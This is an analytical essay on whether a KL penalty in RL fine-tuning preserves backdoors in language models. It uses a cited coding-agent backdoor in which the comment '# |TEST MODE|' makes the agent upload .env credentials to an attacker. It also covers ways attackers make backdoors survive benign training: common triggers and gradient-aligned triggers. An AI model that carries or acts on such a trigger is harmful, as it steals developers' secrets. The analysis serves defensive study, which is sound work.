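# Whether a KL penalty actively preserves backdoors or merely fails to remove them

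## What the question is and what would count as an answer

A KL penalty is a term in the objective used to fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning. It penalises the model for giving responses different probabilities than the reference model gives them. The reference model is a fixed copy, usually of the model as it was before the reinforcement learning began. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. When the reference model has a backdoor, the fine-tuned model often has it too. The penalty may help preserve the backdoor, because losing it would be a departure from the reference model, which the penalty discourages. But the backdoor may also survive because training on ordinary prompts doesn't affect it, with or without a penalty.

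The difference matters to anyone who builds on a model that somebody else supplied. If the penalty actively preserves backdoors, a developer can weaken an unknown backdoor by lowering or dropping the penalty. If it merely fails to remove them, dropping it loses whatever stability it provided without making the model safer.

### Fine-tuning against a reference model

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the text so far. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text and then adapt it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they adjust its parameters so that it reproduces example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model instead generates its own responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and the update makes higher-scoring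 responses more probable. Practitioners call the model in training the "policy", and they call generating responses from its current version "on-policy sampling".

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes two main sources of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model trained on people's preferences scores the response. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the response, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. A reward model only approximates what people want, and Lambert lists recognisable failures in models optimised too far for its score, including repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer.

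The KL penalty is the usual guard against this. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which one can write as

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $\mathcal{D}$ the collection of prompts in the training set. A response is $y$, and $r(x,y)$ is its reward. The symbol $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ stands for the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the reference model gives to the same response. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The number β is the penalty strength: at zero the second term vanishes and only reward counts. The KL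 divergence itself is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it becomes large when the trained model gives high probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model. Training code estimates it by sampling a response from the trained model and subtracting the reference model's log-probability for that response from the trained model's.

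Both averages matter for backdoors because the penalty covers only prompts in $\mathcal{D}$ and, for each prompt, only responses that the current model produces. It does not measure or penalize divergence on prompts that never come up in training.

According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations use a KL penalty as of 2026, but it is becoming less common elsewhere. He notes in the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that reasoning models often went without it and that recipes for agents, models that act through software tools, are now dropping it too. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large model for coding and agent work, removes the penalty from its reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for agents that work in a command-line terminal, sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.0. Lambert, who took part in that project, recalls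 that a small penalty had made training collapses milder but had also lowered the reward. By contrast, *GUI-Libra* (2026), a recipe for agents that operate graphical interfaces, compares runs with and without a small penalty and favours keeping it for stability.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value of β in training with verifiable rewards and treats β = 1 as a severe stress test. These values are only a rough guide across projects, because the same β has a stronger effect when rewards are small.

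### A backdoor in a coding agent

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in an agent that repairs software by reading files and issuing commands. If the code it reads contains the comment "# |TEST MODE|", the agent issues a command that uploads the project's .env file, where developers keep credentials, to an attacker's server. Otherwise, it continues its work, for example by running the script it has just read. The researchers trained the model on pairs of examples that differed only in whether the context included the comment. They matched the context containing the comment with the malicious command and the other with the normal response.

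The comment is the trigger, a prompt that contains it is a triggered prompt, and any other prompt is an ordinary prompt. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. Zhan and colleagues also measure how often the model shows that behaviour on ordinary prompts. This is a useful check because a model that uploaded credentials on every prompt would have an ASR of 100%, but its fault would be obvious and not a backdoor in the usual sense.

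In this scenario, an attacker releases the model, and an unsuspecting developer trains it further on harmless tasks. The developer uses the released model, or a version of it after some SFT, as the reference model. The KL penalty therefore measures how far the model being trained has diverged from one that steals credentials when triggered.

### The suspicion and the rival view

Suppose the reference model uploads the file on 99 per cent of triggered prompts, and that reinforcement learning would reduce this to 1 per cent. The repaired model would then put nearly all its probability on normal commands, to which the reference model assigns very low probability when the trigger is present. The KL divergence on such a prompt is at least 4.5 (in natural logarithms). With β at 0.04, the penalty reduces the reward by about 0.18 on every triggered prompt, which is noticeable if the reward for solving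 a task is 1. At β = 1 the reduction is 4.5, more than the reward for solving the task, and at β = 0.001 it is less than 0.005. The penalty depends only on how far the model's probabilities move from the reference model's, so it discourages removing a flaw as well as losing a skill.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) states the worry for bad outputs of any kind. With a non-zero penalty, a model near the end of training can make bad outputs rarer only by giving up some return, meaning reward minus penalty. In the paper's experiments, however, coefficients of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty, and only a coefficient as high as 10 made a visible difference. The trade-off exists in principle but may be too small to notice at the coefficients people use.

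The rival view starts from the set $\mathcal{D}$. An attacker normally picks a trigger that will not turn up by accident, because accidental activation would expose the backdoor. A developer who does not know the trigger has no reason to write prompts containing it. The calculation above then does not apply, because training never samples a triggered prompt to which the penalty could be applied. The reward also acts only on prompts that training samples. If "# |TEST MODE|" never appears, no run lowers an agent's score for uploading credentials, so there is no pressure against the backdoor for a penalty to counteract.

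Coverage is how often training samples triggered prompts, or prompts similar enough that training on them changes triggered behaviour. Low coverage is an assumption about a particular dataset and trigger, and an attacker can make it false. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) chose as a trigger a stock instruction that recurs in public multiple-choice datasets, so that a developer's clean training data would contain it.

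### Three meanings of "preserves"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one verb for different mechanisms. They make different predictions about a run with β set to zero.

Under direct preservation, the penalty acts on triggered prompts and pulls the model back toward the backdoor behaviour. This requires coverage above zero and something that pushes against the backdoor, such as a reward that scores the upload below an honest repair. Setting β to zero leaves that push unopposed, so the ASR should end up lower than with the penalty. Removing the triggered prompts from the training set should make the difference disappear. More precisely, the penalty holds the model near the probability the reference model gives to the behaviour, so it resists a push in either direction. If the backdoor earns reward, as in the design of Lai and colleagues, the penalty works against its growth, and a run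 at β = 0 could finish with a higher ASR.

Indirect preservation can occur even if the trigger never appears in training. The same parameters produce the responses to triggered and ordinary prompts, so an update that improves ordinary behaviour may also damage the backdoor. A penalty on ordinary prompts restrains such updates and so limits the damage. If this happens, the ASR should again fall further at β = 0. How much further depends on how much training without the penalty would damage the backdoor, which may be very little.

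Passive survival means the backdoor remains because nothing in training acts to remove it. Setting β to zero should then leave the ASR about where it was. In this case, the penalty may still change the model's style or task score, but it does not help preserve the backdoor.

A single run can mix these mechanisms. Replacing the reference model with a clean version, which behaves the same on ordinary prompts but lacks the backdoor, would help separate direct from indirect preservation. Any indirect effect should stay roughly as strong, because the KL penalty on ordinary prompts would be nearly the same with either reference. On triggered prompts, the penalty would now pull the model away from the backdoor.

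### The comparison that decides

The basic test is to train two copies of one backdoored model with the same prompts, reward and learning rate, one with β above zero and the other with β at zero. If the ASR is clearly higher after the penalised run than after the unpenalised one, the penalty preserved something. Survival in a penalised run proves very little on its own. Zhan and colleagues, for example, list a single coefficient of 0.001 for their reinforcement learning, and a backdoor that survives training at that setting is compatible with all three accounts.

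Even in the paired test, the ASR can be 100 per cent after both runs although the backdoor has weakened in one of them. The log-probability that the model gives to the malicious response is a finer measure, and Zhan and colleagues use a measure of this kind to track a backdoor's strength. Sampling noise can also make the two ASRs differ. With 100 triggered prompts and an ASR near 20 per cent, the standard error is 4 percentage points for each run, so two separately tested models have to differ by about 11 points before sampling noise becomes an unlikely explanation. Differences between random seeds add further variation.

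Training without the KL penalty may also break the model. If the model collapses into repetition, it will stop uploading credentials, but it will also stop repairing software. The attack success rate (ASR) would then fall without the backdoor having been removed in a way that helps a developer. A fall in ASR therefore counts as evidence only if the model still performs well on ordinary prompts.

The hardest choice is what to hold equal between the two runs, because changing β changes several other things along with it.

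The simplest comparison trains the models with and without the penalty for the same number of steps, which shows a developer what happens if they remove the penalty and change nothing else. But the unpenalised model will generally have a larger update size, meaning that training moves its parameters or outputs further from where they started. A lower ASR could then reflect the larger update, and a higher learning rate might have produced the same fall with the penalty still in place.

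One can instead stop each run at the same reward and check whether the penalised model retains more of its backdoor for the same improvement at the task. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) used a related design to study ordinary forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained with β at 0.05 and at 0, and compared the gain on the target task with the loss on other tasks. Measuring the fall in ASR instead of the loss on other tasks would make this a backdoor experiment. However, the reward must also reflect real ability. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) varied the penalty weight from 0 to 0.1 and scored the results with both the judge model that had supplied the training reward and a stronger judge. At every weight, the model had learned to exploit the weaker judge, so two runs with equal training reward may differ in real ability. A strongly penalised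 run may also never reach the chosen reward.

The remaining option is to match runs by their measured distance from the reference model. This is practicable because code can log the KL divergence even when β is zero and the divergence plays no part in training; Lambert shows the curve from one such run. There is also a precedent in early work on RLHF for language models, which set a target divergence for penalised runs and used a controller to raise or lower β by at most 2 per cent at each adjustment, so that runs with different seeds ended at the same distance. Matching removes update size as an explanation for any remaining difference. However, if indirect preservation works by keeping the model close to its starting point, two runs at equal distance should have equal ASRs, and a null result would not be evidence against it. Passive survival predicts the same null result, so only the equal-steps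 comparison can distinguish the two.

The prompts used to measure KL divergence also matter. The logged value is normally an average over training prompts, and two models with the same average can still respond quite differently to "# |TEST MODE|".

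## What the objective says about prompts that are sampled and prompts that are not

The training objective is an average over prompts, so we can analyse it one prompt at a time. When training samples a triggered prompt, a short formula gives the share of misbehaviour that an ideal optimiser would leave in place. The objective has no term for triggered prompts that training never samples.

### The optimum for one prompt

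Fix a prompt $x$, and suppose that the model can adopt any distribution over responses to it, whatever it does on other prompts. The part of the objective that concerns this prompt is

$$J_x(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) handles this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a standard device for maximising under a constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to the probability of one response to zero gives

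$$r(x,y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

So $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ equals $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+r(x,y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every response. Taking exponentials,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities total 1. Lambert calls this distribution the "reward-tilted reference". One takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales.

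A zero derivative alone doesn't guarantee a maximum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the rest with an identity, which for one prompt reads

$$J_x(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the model being trained, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The tilted reference $\pi^*$ is therefore the only optimal distribution for that prompt.

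For backdoors the useful form is a ratio between two responses, because $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

The reference model's preference carries over in full, and only a difference in reward can alter it.

### Prompts that training never samples

Put the prompts back together. If $\mathcal{D}(x)$ is the probability that training draws prompt $x$, the whole objective is

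$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \mathcal{D}(x)\,J_x(\pi)$$

When $\mathcal{D}(x)=0$ for every triggered prompt, those prompts contribute neither reward nor KL penalty to $J$. A model that uploads credentials on 99 per cent of triggered prompts therefore gets the same value of $J$ as an otherwise identical model that never does. This holds at β = 0, 0.04 and 10.

If triggered prompts are not sampled, the model's behavior on them depends on where it started and on any side effects of training on other prompts, so the KL penalty could preserve a backdoor only indirectly.

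Unlike an absent trigger, a rare one has a tiny but positive $\mathcal{D}(x)$. This factor multiplies both the reward and the penalty, so it doesn't change the optimum for that prompt. But a smaller value means less training pushes the policy toward that optimum.

### A triggered prompt in the training set

Now let training sample a triggered prompt. The reference model misbehaves on it 99 per cent of the time, and good behaviour earns 1 more reward than misbehaviour. The ratio formula gives the odds of misbehaviour at the optimum:

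$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=99\,e^{-1/\beta}$$

At β = 0.5 the odds of misbehaviour are 99 × 0.135, or 13.4 to 1, so the ideal model still misbehaves about 93 per cent of the time. At β = 0.2 the odds are 0.67 to 1, and it misbehaves about 40 per cent of the time. At β = 0.05 it misbehaves roughly once in five million responses. At β = 0.5 the KL penalty directly preserves the backdoor, which survives even though the reward disfavours it and the optimiser is perfect.

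The break-even point, where the optimum misbehaves exactly half the time, comes from setting the odds to 1. For a reward gap $\Delta$,

$$\beta_{\text{even}}=\frac{\Delta}{\ln 99}\approx 0.22\,\Delta$$

Dymetman gives a more general version for rewards of 0 or 1, which calculates the β that produces any chosen share of acceptable responses. For a share of one half, it gives the same 0.22. Halving β from this break-even value to about 0.11 is enough to reduce how often the backdoor works from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

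Strengthening the backdoor lowers the break-even β only slowly, because the reference model's odds of misbehaving enter through a logarithm. If the reference model misbehaves 99.99 per cent of the time, the break-even β falls from 0.22 to 0.11. If it gives one good response in a million, the break-even β is 0.07. At β = 0.04, a common setting, the reference model would have to misbehave on all but one in 72 billion responses for the optimal policy to misbehave half the time. When the reward difference is a full point, a KL penalty of ordinary size therefore can't preserve a backdoor at the optimum.

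The size of the reward gap matters far more. At β = 0.04 the break-even gap is 0.18, so lowering the backdoor's reward by only 0.1 leaves it in the majority. At the coefficient of 0.001 used by Zhan and colleagues, applied to raw rewards, a gap of 0.005 would be enough to put the backdoor in the minority.

The gap in reward can also be zero. In that coding-agent study, the agent gets full credit for a patch that resolves the issue, partial credit for one that resembles the correct patch, and nothing for no patch. An agent that uploads the credentials and then fixes the bug gets the same reward as one that only fixes the bug. With equal rewards the exponential is 1, and the optimum misbehaves 99 per cent of the time at every β above zero. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) studies this property because it makes models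 less varied. If one correct answer is much more likely than another under the reference model, training preserves that difference, and the paper points out that lowering β does not make the less likely answer more likely.

When the two behaviours earn equal reward, even a very small β has a different effect from β = 0. With no penalty, every mixture of the two scores equally, which Dymetman calls a degeneracy of pure reward maximisation. A penalty of any size makes the reference model's proportions optimal. On a sampled triggered prompt, a penalty would therefore restore a backdoor that other training had happened to weaken, while a run at β = 0 would leave it weakened. This is probably the more likely form of direct preservation in practice, since small coefficients and rewards that don't penalise the bad behaviour are both common.

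All of this assumes that the model can adopt any distribution on each prompt separately. Dymetman shows how this assumption can fail, using a toy model that writes three tokens and earns reward when the first and last match, but chooses the last token without access to the first. At β = 0.1, the ideal optimum would spread probability over the nine valid sequences in nearly the same proportions as the reference model. Gradient ascent instead put 97 per cent of the probability on one of them. The invalid sequences ended up with almost no probability, as the formula predicts. The formula may therefore be a fair guide to whether a penalised reward can remove a behaviour, but a poor guide to what replaces it.

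### How often training meets the trigger

Zhan and colleagues trained their two larger models for 150 updates of 32 tasks each, for a total of 4,800 prompts. (The smallest model got 8 tasks per update, or 1,200 prompts.) If one prompt in a million contains a trigger, the expected number of triggered prompts in a run of 4,800 is 0.0048, or about one in every 200 runs. The chance that a run includes any triggered prompt is lower still, because the 4,800 prompts were three passes over 1,600 distinct tasks.

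This count is arguably too strict for an agent, which may open a file containing the trigger halfway through a task and so could encounter it on any turn. With 4,800 prompts, four attempts per task and up to 15 turns per attempt, a run has at most 288,000 turns. A trigger that appeared in one turn in a million would then appear 0.29 times on average. Even this figure is generous, because the four attempts start from the same repository and the agent therefore reads less varied text than the number of turns suggests. By contrast, a phrase that occurs in one prompt in a hundred would appear in about 48 of the 4,800 prompts.

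Meeting the trigger is also not enough. Zhan and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that samples several responses to one prompt and scores them against each other. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the score of a response, known as its advantage, as

$$A=\frac{r-\text{mean reward}}{\text{standard deviation of reward}}$$

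In practice GRPO takes the mean and standard deviation from the group itself. The sign of the advantage decides whether the update raises or lowers a response's probability. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every numerator is zero, and the reward contributes nothing to the update. (Code adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

Take four responses from a model that misbehaves 99 per cent of the time. The chance that they include both kinds of behaviour is

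$$1-0.99^4-0.01^4\approx 0.039$$

In the other 96 per cent of groups, nearly all of which contain four misbehaving responses, the reward does not push against the backdoor, however low the responses score. Training would have to visit about 25 triggered prompts to get one mixed group. With a one-in-a-million trigger, that means one mixed group in more than 5,000 runs. Larger groups help somewhat, since 15 per cent of groups of 16 are mixed. A weaker backdoor is much more exposed, because 59 per cent of groups of four are mixed when the rate of misbehaviour is 20 per cent.

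This calculation assumes that the reward depends only on the backdoor. If two misbehaving responses also differ in whether they fix the bug, the group does provide a signal, but that signal is about fixing bugs.

When a group is mixed, the advantages are large. With one good response among four, the good one gets +1.73 and each bad one −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore changes how strong a given β is relative to the reward. Mroueh shows that in GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1, the effective reward gap is about $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the model's current success rate. The gap is about 10 when the model behaves well 1 per cent of the time, and it never falls below 2. At β = 0.2, the optimum for raw rewards leaves 40 per cent misbehaviour, while the optimum under GRPO's scaling leaves at most 0.5 per cent. Mroueh's analysis uses the exact success rate, which four samples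 estimate badly when successes are rare. For a strong backdoor, then, GRPO weakens the penalty relative to the reward at the optimum, but most groups give no reward signal to move the model towards that optimum.

### The penalty's pull starts at zero

When training starts from the reference model, the penalty initially has no effect on the update. Let $p$ be the probability of misbehaviour on a triggered prompt and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model's value. Treating misbehaviour and good behaviour as the only two options, the slope of the KL divergence is

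$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}}{dp}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

This is the distance between the two models in log-odds, which is zero when they agree and grows as they differ more. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) gives the equivalent expression for any number of options, which is also zero when the model equals the reference.

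The penalty acts like a spring, pulling the model back harder the further it moves from the reference model. In the example with a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.2, the reward pushes against the backdoor with a constant force of 1. The penalty's opposing pull is 0 when the model misbehaves 99 per cent of the time, 0.48 at 90 per cent and 0.92 at 50 per cent. It reaches 1 at 40 per cent, where the forces balance, which matches the optimum from the closed formula. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same spring-like drift in a simplified model of training with verifiable rewards. There, the change in $p$ at each step also carries a factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at even odds but 0.0099 at 99 per cent. Near the reference model, a confident backdoor therefore changes slowly, whether the force comes from the reward or the penalty.

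With the same samples, the first update should therefore be the same with or without the penalty. The two runs can diverge only after something other than the penalty has changed the model. A short run with small updates may end before the penalty has much effect. In that case, finding the same ASR at β = 0 and β = 0.04 would be weak evidence of what the penalty does in a long run.

Amos shows that when two distributions are nearly equal, rounding can erase a small true gradient or leave a residue where the gradient should be zero. In an earlier distillation experiment that Amos describes, a common optimiser amplified such residues until a student model that started identical to its teacher drifted away from it. Amos does not measure the effect on large training runs and notes that the reward gradient may outweigh it early in training.

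### What "with a penalty" means in code

So far the argument has taken for granted that a training program follows the gradient of the KL divergence it names. Many do not. The exact divergence requires a sum over every possible response, so programs estimate it from sampled tokens. Write $s=\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the log-ratio of a token that the current model has sampled. Three estimators are in use:

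$$K_1=s,\qquad K_2=\tfrac12 s^2,\qquad K_3=s+e^{-s}-1$$

$K_1$ and $K_3$ both have the correct average value. $K_2$ is accurate only when the two models are close.

A correct value does not ensure a correct gradient. The KL divergence depends on the model's parameters in two ways: through the log-ratio of each response and through how often each response comes up. When a program adds an estimate to the loss and differentiates it automatically, the software treats the sampled responses as given and misses the dependence on sampling. For $K_1$ this is fatal. The reference model is fixed, so the gradient of $s$ is just the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$, and its average over the model's own samples is

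$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

The expected gradient of such a penalty is zero for any β. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) describes $K_1$ used in this way as having "correct value but wrong gradient", and finds that $K_2$ has the wrong value but the right gradient.

When $K_3$ is used in the loss, its expected gradient is that of the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is weighted by the reference model's probabilities. The objective as written uses the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The original description of GRPO used $K_3$ in the loss.

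Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested these choices by training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They set β between 0.05 and 1, and either added the estimate to the loss or subtracted it from the reward. Subtracting $K_1$ from the reward gives the correct gradient for the reverse divergence, because the reinforcement learning update accounts for the sampling.

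| Estimator and place | What its average gradient follows | Training behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | reverse KL, as intended | stable |
| $K_1$ in the loss | nothing (zero on average) | often unstable |
| $K_3$ in the reward | a biased version of reverse KL | partial or complete collapse |
| $K_3$ in the loss | forward KL, token by token | stable |

When training with $K_1$ in the loss remained stable, the models performed much as they did with no penalty, as expected from a zero gradient. The instability in the other runs may come from noise, since a term that averages to zero still perturbs each update. Shah and colleagues got better scores with $K_1$ in the reward than with the other stable option. They also note that none of the four settings has an unbiased gradient when the responses come from an older copy of the model, as they do in much large-scale training.

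The direction of the divergence changes how much of a backdoor the optimum keeps. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the optimum under a forward penalty, which in the notation used here is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{c(x)-r(x,y)}$$

with $c(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities total 1. The exponential has gone. Solving this for the running example, with a reference model that misbehaves 99 per cent of the time and a reward gap of 1, gives quite different figures from the reverse penalty at the same β:

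| β | Misbehaviour left by a reverse penalty | Misbehaviour left by a forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 10% |
| 0.05 | about 1 in 5 million | 5% |
| 0.001 | effectively none | 0.1% |

The forward penalty protects the backdoor less than the reverse penalty at large β and far more at small β. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a general bound that implies this pattern. Under a forward penalty, the probability left on inferior responses is at most β times the reference model's probability for them, divided by the reward gap. That probability therefore shrinks in proportion to β, whereas under a reverse penalty it shrinks exponentially in 1/β. The rates differ because the reverse divergence stays finite when the model gives up the behaviour completely. In this example it is $\ln 100\approx 4.6$, so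 a small β makes the penalty trivial. The forward divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for a behaviour common in the reference approaches zero, so some of the behaviour always remains at the optimum.

A 5 per cent residue would matter to anyone deploying the model, so the forward form is the more plausible candidate for direct preservation at ordinary coefficients. Two things weaken this inference. First, the table treats a whole response as one choice, while $K_3$ in the loss acts on each token in turn. Second, if the model has reduced misbehaviour to 1 per cent, about 99 per cent of the average forward pull toward the backdoor comes from the 1 per cent of responses that still misbehave. Most groups of four contain none of these, so a short run may seldom be subject to the pull that determines its theoretical optimum.

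So the label on a run doesn't identify which penalty acted on the model. Zhan and colleagues list the coefficient of a "KL loss", which suggests a term in the loss and not in the reward, but they don't name the estimator alongside it. A paired test would be least informative if the program used $K_1$ in the loss. The runs at β = 0.05 and β = 0 would then differ only in noise, and equal ASRs would not show whether penalties preserve backdoors. The training log wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because the logged $K_1$ values would give the correct divergence even though the penalty did nothing to restrain it.

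## How training on ordinary prompts can change triggered behaviour

Training can change what the model does on triggered prompts even if it never samples one, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. This side effect may weaken or strengthen the backdoor. Indirect preservation depends on how large the side effect is and how much of it a KL penalty prevents.

### How an update carries over to other prompts

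*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) studies how learning one example changes a model's predictions on others. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. To a first approximation, one update changes the log-probabilities on any prompt, including prompts outside the training set, by a sum over the training prompts. Each term multiplies the return on a training prompt by a measure of how similar its gradients are to those of the prompt in question.

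Tomihari also measured one component of this similarity. Just before choosing a token, a model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called features. In two models of about 3 billion parameters, the features of different samples had average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The lowest values were 0.25 and 0.04, so some pairs had very little in common.

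In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated the effect of sharing parameters. They trained a very small transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a faulty checker that accepted both the right answer and one chosen wrong answer to each problem. They varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer. When each problem had a different one, the share of rewarded responses that were wrong fell from about 0.13 to 0.025, even though the checker always accepted each wrong answer on its own problem. The checker rejected that answer on the other 63 problems, and the updates from those problems made it less likely on all 64. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share ended at 0.16 on average, with wide variation between seeds. The trend nearly disappeared in a version with separate parameters for each problem.

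Training sampled all 64 problems, so this is not a backdoor experiment, but it suggests why on-policy training may affect a backdoor only slightly. In the analysis by Li and colleagues, training on other prompts shifts an answer in proportion to how often the model gives that answer on those prompts. A model with a selective backdoor almost never produces the malicious command on ordinary prompts, so training has almost no chance to penalize it. Training could still affect the backdoor indirectly, for example through a general change in how the model writes commands.

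### The first-order formula

Zhan and colleagues measure a backdoor by its loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}$, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the malicious response on triggered prompts. A lower loss means a stronger backdoor. Let $G_{\mathrm{bd}}$ be the gradient of this loss, the direction in parameter space in which it rises fastest, and let $G_{\mathrm{cl}}$ be the gradient of the loss on benign examples. One step of benign training with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta G_{\mathrm{cl}}$. To first order,

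$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta-\eta G_{\mathrm{cl}})\approx\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta)-\eta\,G_{\mathrm{bd}}^{\top}G_{\mathrm{cl}}$$

The inner product $G_{\mathrm{bd}}^{\top}G_{\mathrm{cl}}$ multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds the results. If it is positive, the step that improves the benign task also lowers the backdoor loss, which strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor.

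In a two-parameter model with $G_{\mathrm{bd}}=(-1,0)$ and $G_{\mathrm{cl}}=(-0.5,2)$, the inner product is 0.5, so a benign update with $\eta=0.1$ lowers the backdoor loss by 0.05. Most of the update goes into the second parameter, which has no effect on the backdoor. If the first entry of $G_{\mathrm{cl}}$ were +0.5 instead, the update would raise the backdoor loss by 0.05.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proposed that an attacker could exploit this by choosing a trigger whose gradient aligns with that of the clean task, so that a developer's own fine-tuning helps maintain the backdoor.

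Zhan and colleagues derive two quantities from the formula. Backdoor strength is

$$S=-\log(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}+\epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant for numerical stability. Gradient compatibility is

$$C=\frac{G_{\mathrm{bd}}^{\top}G_{\mathrm{cl}}}{\lVert G_{\mathrm{bd}}\rVert}$$

which is the part of the benign gradient that lies along the backdoor's gradient.

Both are easier to read in log-odds. For a single triggered prompt, let $z$ be the log-odds of the malicious response against everything else. The backdoor loss is then $\log(1+e^{-z})$, which is close to $e^{-z}$ when the backdoor is strong, so $S$ is roughly $z$ itself. Zhan and colleagues measured strengths of 9.5 to 10.9 in their three models before benign training, which corresponds to odds of more than 13,000 to 1. The effect of one benign step becomes

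$$z'\approx z+\eta\,\lVert\nabla z\rVert\,C$$

Strength is therefore how far the log-odds must fall before the malicious response is no longer the more likely one. Compatibility determines which way the log-odds first move and helps determine how fast. For a strong backdoor, the loss barely changes at first even if the log-odds are falling steadily, because its gradient contains a factor of one minus the probability of the malicious response, which is tiny when the backdoor is strong.

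The compatibility was −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135 in the three models, so a small step of benign training should weaken each backdoor. The number also measures how strengthening the backdoor affects the benign task. At −0.079, a parameter step of length 0.1 in the direction that most strengthens the backdoor would raise the benign loss by about 0.008. Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors with higher strength and compatibility generally survived SFT better.

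These measurements used the gradient of supervised training. In reinforcement learning, the gradient of the reward replaces $G_{\mathrm{cl}}$ (with the sign reversed, since training maximises reward), and it may point in a different direction. Zhan and colleagues warn that their approximation doesn't predict the effects of reinforcement learning.

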